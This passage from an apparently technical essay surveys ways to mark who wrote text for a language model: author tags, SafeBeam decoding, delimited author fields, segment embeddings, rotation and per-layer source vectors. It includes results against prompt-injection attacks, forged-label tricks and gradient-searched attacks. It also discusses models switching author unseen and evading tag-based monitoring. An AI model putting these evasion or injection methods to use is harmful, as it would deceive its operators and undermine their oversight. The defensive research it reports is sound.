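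Dearnaley also describes a reverse arrangement, where AI mode is the default and the software suppresses a tag that would start human mode. He considers it logically equivalent to the first version, though it might affect the model differently. Both versions keep the model in AI mode. To keep a predictor in human mode, the operator would have to start with HUMAN_TAG and either block AI_TAG or stop generation when it appears.

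Quotations are a bigger problem in this direction. When a person quotes a chatbot, an AI wrote the quoted words, so a model that predicts them accurately is imitating an AI. The operator could stop the model at the start of the quotation and have a person fill it in, or block the tag and accept that the articles will never quote an AI. Dearnaley similarly proposes a separate tag in his own scheme for an AI quoting a badly behaved AI, so that software can block those quotations.

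### Steering away from a tag

Blocking a tag doesn't change the text that made it likely. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used the probability of a harmful-content tag to choose which text to generate. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters, inserting the tag at random positions in harmful text and never in safe text. The tags amounted to 5% of the harmful text's length; rates of 3% and 10% worked less well.

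Their method, SafeBeam, keeps several possible continuations at once. At each step, it extends each of them by one token in several ways and checks how likely the tag is to come next. It discards the half with the highest tag probabilities, then keeps the most probable of the rest. Here is how it would treat four continuations if the tag were AI_TAG, with invented numbers:

| Continuation | Probability of the text | Probability of AI_TAG next | Result |
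|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.030 | Discarded |
| B | 0.25 | 0.004 | Kept first |
| C | 0.15 | 0.002 | Kept second |
| D | 0.10 | 0.041 | Discarded |

Ordinary generation would favour A, even with AI_TAG blocked. SafeBeam prefers B because the text of A already suggests an AI author.

Maini and colleagues measured how often harmful requests succeeded after they had fine-tuned each model on harmless maths problems, which tends to weaken earlier safety training:

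| Pretraining | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Harmful text rewritten, with refusals and moral lessons added | 20.0% |
| The same, with the tag and SafeBeam | 8.4% |

Together, the tag and SafeBeam cut the success rate of harmful prompts to less than half of what it was after the changes to the data. Keeping only the safest text made the model more vulnerable, which is another reason to label unwanted text instead of discarding it. Before any fine-tuning, harmful prompts succeeded 44% of the time on the ordinary model and 11% on the safety-trained one.

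When the model was trained with the tag only during instruction tuning, attacks succeeded about 30% of the time, compared with about 8% when it was trained with the tag in pretraining. The difference may overstate the benefit of early tagging, because the first model had standard pretraining and so apparently lacked the rewritten data too. Maini and colleagues also included some tagged examples in their main model's instruction tuning so that the tag would keep its meaning. A developer who tunes a predictor after pretraining could do the same with author tags.

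In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, the same group (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) later compared starting these measures at the beginning, after 20% or after 60% of 600 billion training tokens. SafeBeam generally worked best with tags from the beginning. But when an algorithm searched for text that would break each model's defences, SafeBeam resisted these attacks better in models where the measures started later. Early tags also made SafeBeam refuse slightly more harmless requests, although a larger share of the answers it gave were helpful.

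An author tag would be a harder test for SafeBeam, because an AI's ideas can appear in prose that reads like a person's. Searching for text with a low probability of AI_TAG would favour such prose and could make an AI's influence harder to notice. SafeBeam also discards half of the continuations even when none of them suggests an AI author, so its output doesn't follow the predictor's probabilities.

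### Changing author without a tag

The main objection to all these methods is that a model may start to write as a different author without generating a tag. Blocking the tag then doesn't prevent the switch, and a reading based on the tag may stay low even though the author has changed. *Refusal Tokens* acknowledges a similar weakness, which is that its tokens are not guaranteed to match the model's behaviour.

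Dearnaley agrees that such a change would be a clear failure of his scheme, but he argues that the model should be extremely unlikely to make it, because a correctly built training set would contain no example of an AI taking on human motives without AI_END. He still wants researchers to try to provoke it. He also worries about a less obvious failure, in which the model stays in AI mode but finds bad moral arguments for what a selfish person would want.

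His reply is weaker for a predictor trained on the web, where people paste chatbot paragraphs into their own posts. If such a post has a single "human" tag, it teaches the model that authors can change without one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model expects an AI to take over at a certain point with a probability of 10%. Blocking AI_TAG removes only the changes that would have come with a tag:

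| Share of changes tagged in training | Chance of an AI taking over after blocking |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 2.2% |
| 50% | 5.3% |

In the second row, for example, 8 of the 10 percentage points come from tagged changes and 2 from untagged ones, so the chance after blocking is 0.02 / 0.92. How well blocking works therefore depends on how carefully the developer labelled changes of author within documents.

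The hostile prompts in Korbak and colleagues' tests worked even though the researchers blocked the bad tag at every step. On personal information, the most effective prompt they list against the tagged model was a row of email addresses. It scored 0.058, compared with 0.036 for the most effective prompt against the ordinary model (higher is worse). On toxicity, the tagged model did much better, scoring 0.16 against the ordinary model's 0.96.

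Dearnaley suggests having several models check each other. If each is in the wrong mode 1% of the time, and independently of the others, at least two out of three are wrong with a probability of

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

A commenter on the essay objected that the models would not be independent, because they would share errors from the training data. If one prompt puts all three in the wrong mode, the failure rate goes back to 1%. Dearnaley accepted the objection and added it to his list of possible problems.

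The commenter's broader criticism was that people who write such a dataset, with or without help from language models, will make systematic mistakes. Dearnaley answered that every method based on human feedback has this weakness, and that the first model only has to be good enough to help improve the next one. The commenter replied that a model trained on mistaken data is less likely than usual to help find the mistakes.

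Another commenter argued that most of the problem's difficulty lies in producing data that reliably teaches good behaviour, and Dearnaley agreed that this was the hard part. Author labels avoid some of this difficulty because who wrote a document is a matter of fact, though records of it are often missing.

Commenters also pointed out that a hacker or employee with access to the raw model could remove the block. Dearnaley assumes that the company keeps its model private and protects the software that controls the tags. One suggestion, in a comment under his earlier post, is to train a second model to copy the first with the dangerous mode permanently switched off, and release only the copy.

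A monitor that doesn't rely on a tag could catch some changes of author that the model makes without one. Dearnaley proposes simple classifiers that detect the mode from the model's activations and predict when the mode is about to change. Sam and colleagues found that such classifiers separated safe from harmful text best in models trained with the tag from the start. Training with author tags might similarly make the author easier to detect from the activations, even when the software blocks every tag in the output.

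## Can one label be both protected and readable?

Anyone can type a text header, and a reserved tag can't describe a kind of author that the developer never planned for. A label can avoid both problems by using reserved tokens as delimiters around ordinary words. The delimiters show that the operator's software placed the label, and the words between them describe the author.

### Role names and project names

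Llama 3's chat format has labels of this kind. Its template, reproduced in *Instructional Segment Embedding* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), starts every turn with a reserved token that opens a header. The role name ("system", "user" or "assistant") follows as an ordinary word, and another reserved token closes the header. In one of their own prompts, Wu and colleagues put the word "data" in the same place, above an email that the model had to rewrite. They didn't need to add "data" to the vocabulary, though they did fine-tune their models on prompts with a data section.

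*StarCoder* (2023) describes a 15.5-billion-parameter model for writing code that learned similar fields in pretraining. Its training files came from GitHub, a website where programmers share projects. A file could start with the project's name, the file's name and the project's number of stars, which users give to projects they like. A different reserved token introduced each field, and a line break separated the fields from the code. The developers grouped star counts into five ranges, from 0 to more than 1,000, so that the model wouldn't overfit to exact numbers.

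StarCoder's developers included each field at random with a probability of 20%, so that the model would also work without it. Because they chose separately for each field, about 51% of files had no fields (0.8³) and fewer than 1% had all three (0.2³). *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) describes the successor model, which kept a reserved token for the project's name.

StarCoder also used a simple author label in GitHub discussions. A reserved token separated the comments, and each comment began with a pseudonym such as "username_1" and a colon. The pseudonyms protected people's privacy but still showed which comments had the same author. Only the start of the label was reserved, because the name ended with a colon, which anyone can type.

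In *Beyond URLs*, Fan and colleagues put the URL or other metadata between two reserved tokens. They left the metadata out of a random 10% of training text and repeated it whenever a long document continued in a new training sequence. When they tested the models without metadata, they put the two tokens before each text with nothing between them. The one-point gain from full URLs mentioned earlier comes from this test. An empty author field could similarly mean that the operator doesn't know who wrote the text.

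### An author field in training and use

Suppose a developer adds AUTHOR_OPEN and AUTHOR_CLOSE to the imaginary tokenizer from earlier. A human document would then start like this:

| Token | Id | Who can produce this id? |
|---|---|---|
| AUTHOR_OPEN | 50001 | Only the operator's software |
| " human" | 1692 | Anyone |
| AUTHOR_CLOSE | 50002 | Only the operator's software |
| "Snow" | 20417 | Anyone |

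The word " human" has the same id as in any other sentence, so the model can use what it has already learned about the word. The delimiters appear only where the trainer put them, so the model can also learn that a description between them is nearly always right.

The developer would fill in the field on every document whose author they know, leave it empty or omit it on the rest, and exclude the field from the loss. As with text headers, the descriptions should vary, for example "a retired nurse" or "a chatbot edited by a journalist". Some fields should also appear partway through a training sequence, where the author changes.

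In normal use, the software builds the prompt like this:

```
ids = [AUTHOR_OPEN]
ids += encode_ordinary(" human")
ids += [AUTHOR_CLOSE]
ids += encode_ordinary(text)
```

To request joint authorship, the operator replaces " human" with " a human and an AI working together". The operator can also place a field after a downloaded article to label the review that follows. The delimiters mark that field as genuine, so the model doesn't have to rely on its position.

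Delimiters also make it easier than text headers do to stop the model from switching author, because blocking AUTHOR_OPEN prevents the model from starting an author field, whatever its wording. But the token's probability would show only that a change of author was likely, and the software would have to run the model further to identify the new author.

Suppose a forger writes the names of both delimiters on a web page, with "human" between them. If the software encodes the page as ordinary text, the model receives the word " human" and some subwords, but neither reserved id. The forger gains little more than they would from a plain header, though the spelling may help, since Zhan and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B could often recognise a chat marker from its characters alone.

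If the software encodes the page unsafely, a forger can do more harm with an author field than with a reserved tag. With HUMAN_TAG, the forger can only claim that a human wrote the text, but with the field's delimiters, they can insert any description they like.

### When someone else supplies the words

The delimiters protect the field only if the operator also controls the words inside it. A writing service might let customers describe the author in a text box, or the operator's software might copy the byline from a web page into the field. In both cases the delimiters are genuine, but someone other than the operator wrote the description. A false description in the field is more dangerous than a false byline in the text, because the model may rely on the field after training on accurate descriptions there.

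Words encoded as ordinary text can't contain AUTHOR_CLOSE, so a customer can't end the field early and add reserved tokens. But the customer can still write "human". The operator could offer a menu of descriptions instead of a text box, which is safer but gives customers less freedom to ask for new kinds of author.

A developer could also add a separate pair of delimiters for unverified claims. In training, bylines copied from web pages would go between these new delimiters, while descriptions from reliable records would go between AUTHOR_OPEN and AUTHOR_CLOSE. The model could then learn how often each kind of label is right.

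### Labels outside the text

A label can also reach the model without being part of the text. The software sends the model two lists of equal length, one with the token ids and one with a number for the source of each token. Here, source 0 is the operator and source 1 is a web page, and the ids are made up:

| | "Review" | " this" | ":" | "Author" | ":" | " human" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token id | 9904 | 611 | 27 | 8121 | 27 | 1692 |
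| Source | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The tokenizer produces only the first list. The software fills in the second from its own record of where each piece of text came from, so every token from the web page gets source 1, whatever the page contains. This holds even if the tokenizer mistakenly converts a typed marker to a reserved id, as long as the software makes no exception for reserved tokens.

Wu and colleagues use the source number to look up a learned vector, which they call an instructional segment embedding, and add it to the token's usual input vector:

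input vector = token vector + segment vector

There are four segment vectors, one each for the system prompt, the user's message, outside data and the model's own output. In a model whose vectors have 4,096 numbers each, such as Llama 3.1 8B, they add only 16,384 numbers. The idea comes from BERT, an older language model that used segment vectors to distinguish two passages.

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, change the token's vector by a fixed rule instead of adding a learned one. For every token of outside data, they rotate the vector by 90 degrees, two numbers at a time:

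(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, …) → (−x₂, x₁, −x₄, x₃, …)

The vectors of instructions stay as they were. Here is what the two methods do to an invented vector for " human" when the word comes from a web page:

| Method | Vector for " human" |
|---|---|
| No source label | (0.2, −0.5, 0.7, 0.1) |
| Add the segment vector (0.3, 0.1, −0.2, 0.4) | (0.5, −0.4, 0.5, 0.5) |
| Rotate by 90 degrees | (0.5, 0.2, −0.1, 0.7) |

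The rotation adds no trainable parameters and preserves the vector's length. Zverev and colleagues tested eight angles from 22.5 to 180 degrees on Qwen3-8B, and 90 degrees separated instructions from data best.

Wu and colleagues argue that delimiters put the label in only a few tokens, so its influence is likely to fade when the model reads something as long as a novel. A label on every token is present through to the end. But repeating the label adds no new evidence about the author, so a long passage of machine-like prose could outweigh it just as it could outweigh a single tag. Both groups worked mainly with single-turn prompts, so their results don't show how well the label's influence lasts through a long document.

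### How well segment vectors work

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on about 50,000 examples of instructions and tested it on 208 prompts with an attacker's instruction hidden in the data. The instruction told the model to print the word "hacked", and the model resisted the attack if its answer didn't contain that word. The table gives the average over 17 kinds of attack:

| Prompt format | Resisted, ordinary training | Resisted, training that included attacks |
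|---|---|---|
| Plain-text headings | 24.8% | 90.0% |
| Plain-text headings and segment vectors | 24.5% | 94.6% |
| Reserved delimiters | 24.8% | 99.7% |
| Reserved delimiters and segment vectors | 51.0% | 99.8% |

With ordinary training, the segment vectors helped only when combined with reserved delimiters. When the training included attacks, delimiters alone were almost perfect, so the vectors could add little. The vectors helped more when the attacker's instruction came both before and after the data, an arrangement the training didn't cover. There, they raised resistance from 82.9% to 90.3%. The quality of the model's ordinary answers hardly changed.

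In another experiment, Wu and colleagues deliberately gave outside data the vector for user messages, as would happen if the operator's software recorded the wrong source. Across three versions of Llama-3-8B, resistance to a simple attack fell by 6 to 10 percentage points. In two of the three, the mislabelled model still did better than one without segment vectors.

### How well rotation works

Zverev and colleagues measured separation with 9,160 examples. In each, they put an extra instruction among the user's instructions in one prompt and in the data in another. The score is the share of extra instructions that the model ignores in the data, out of those it carries out among the instructions. They included no attacks in the training. These are their results for four models:

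| Model | Delimiters and an explanation | Segment vectors | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.7% | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3% | 62.2% | 80.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.8% | 41.9% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.3% | 34.7% | 71.4% |

The largest gain, 44.1 points, was on Mistral 7B, but that model also became worse at following instructions. It carried out 25.3% of the extra instructions when they were in the right place, down from 45.0% with delimiters. The other models kept most of their usefulness.

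Rotation also made prompt injection less successful, but didn't eliminate it. On one benchmark of attacks hidden in ordinary text, the average success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9%. On another, it fell from 45.6% to 28.1%.

Segment vectors did much worse here than in Wu and colleagues' experiments. Zverev and colleagues offer a possible explanation. They trained simple classifiers to tell instructions from data at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B. With segment vectors, the classifiers were perfect at the input, but in later layers they did little better than on the model with delimiters. The classifiers stayed more accurate throughout with rotation.

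To check that the rotation caused the improvement, the researchers used the unrotated vectors for the attacker's instruction and changed nothing else in the prompt. The model then followed that instruction almost twice as often.

### Repeating the label in every layer

If the label fades as the model processes it, the model could receive it again at each layer. Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, give every layer its own set of source vectors. For token i at layer j, the model computes

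new internal vector = internal vector + Sⱼ[source of token i]

where Sⱼ is the table of source vectors for layer j. For Llama 3.1 8B with three sources, this adds about 400,000 numbers, or 0.005% of the model's size.

Kariyappa and Suh trained three models on examples that included attacks. Hand-written attacks then succeeded at most 1% of the time with any of the labels. To find a difference between the labels, they used an algorithm with full access to the model to search for text that makes an attack succeed. The table gives the success rates of these attacks after fine-tuning on correct answers and after preference training, the method that SecAlign uses.

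| Model and training | Reserved delimiters | Vector at the input | Vector at every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuning | 38.0% | 48.1% | 4.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, preference training | 29.1% | 46.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuning | 88.0% | 36.6% | 22.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, preference training | 32.0% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning | 77.0% | 19.9% | 11.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, preference training | 13.0% | 4.0% | 2.8% |

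The vector at every layer did best in all six cases, though Kariyappa and Suh did not test rotation. On Qwen2.5, they had to start with source vectors five times as large as on the Llama models, because Qwen2.5's internal vectors are larger and smaller source vectors changed them too little. They do not guarantee that a stronger attack would fail.

These methods also don't stop a model from judging a text by its style. Ye and colleagues argue that defences have to deal with this, because an attacker controls the style.

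### Using these labels for authorship

All three experiments taught models to distinguish instructions from data. To label authorship, the developer could give every token in pretraining a source number that stands for "unknown", "human" or "AI". If a person's blog post quotes a chatbot, the quotation could get the AI number and the rest of the post could get the human number.

The operator also has to label the text that the model generates. This requires care where the author changes, because the model predicts each token from the position before it. If a review by a human follows an article by an AI, the model predicts the review's first word at the article's last token, which has the AI label. The software therefore needs to insert at least one token with the human label, such as a reserved delimiter, before the review begins.

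The model can't generate a source number, so it can't switch to another author's label as it could with AI_TAG. But the operator also loses a warning sign, because there is no tag whose probability they could monitor. The model could still start writing like an AI while the software kept labeling its text "human".

Here is how the designs compare for authorship:

| | Author field | Source vectors | Rotation |
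|---|---|---|---|
| Added to the model | Two vocabulary entries | A vector for each type of author, at the input or in every layer | A fixed rule, with nothing new to learn |
| Text without a label | Leave the field out or empty | Add no vector | Don't rotate |
| New type of author | Write new words | Train a new vector | Choose and train with a new rotation |
| The operator's software must | Encode outside text safely and control the words in the field | Record the source of every token | Record the source of every token |

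Every design also needs some unlabelled training text, for the reasons given earlier. The numbers added are negligible, so most of the training cost comes from the labelled data.

Zverev and colleagues needed only 51,800 examples and at most three hours on eight H100 chips to fine-tune each model. But their dataset already stored instructions and data separately, while web pages rarely come with a reliable record of who wrote them. A model also has to learn from author labels how different kinds of author write, which probably takes far more than 51,800 examples. Wu and colleagues suggest using segment vectors in pretraining but leave this for future work.

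An author field also works with any software that accepts token ids. Source vectors and rotation need a program that accepts a second list, and a vector at every layer requires changes throughout the model. As with reserved tags, none of these designs restricts someone who has the weights.

### Separating the author from the source

A developer could also use the source number only to show who supplied the text, and name the author in words. Text from the operator would have source 0 and everything else source 1. The operator could then write "Author: human" as a plain header. A copy of that header on a web page would have source 1, so the model would receive different input vectors for it.

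This needs only two source numbers, however many kinds of author the operator wants to describe. The training data would have to include source 1 text with headers that were often wrong, so that the model learned to rely only on headers with source 0. Nobody appears to have tested this combination. The models in Zverev and colleagues' experiments still obeyed some instructions in rotated text, so a forged header with source 1 would probably still have some influence.
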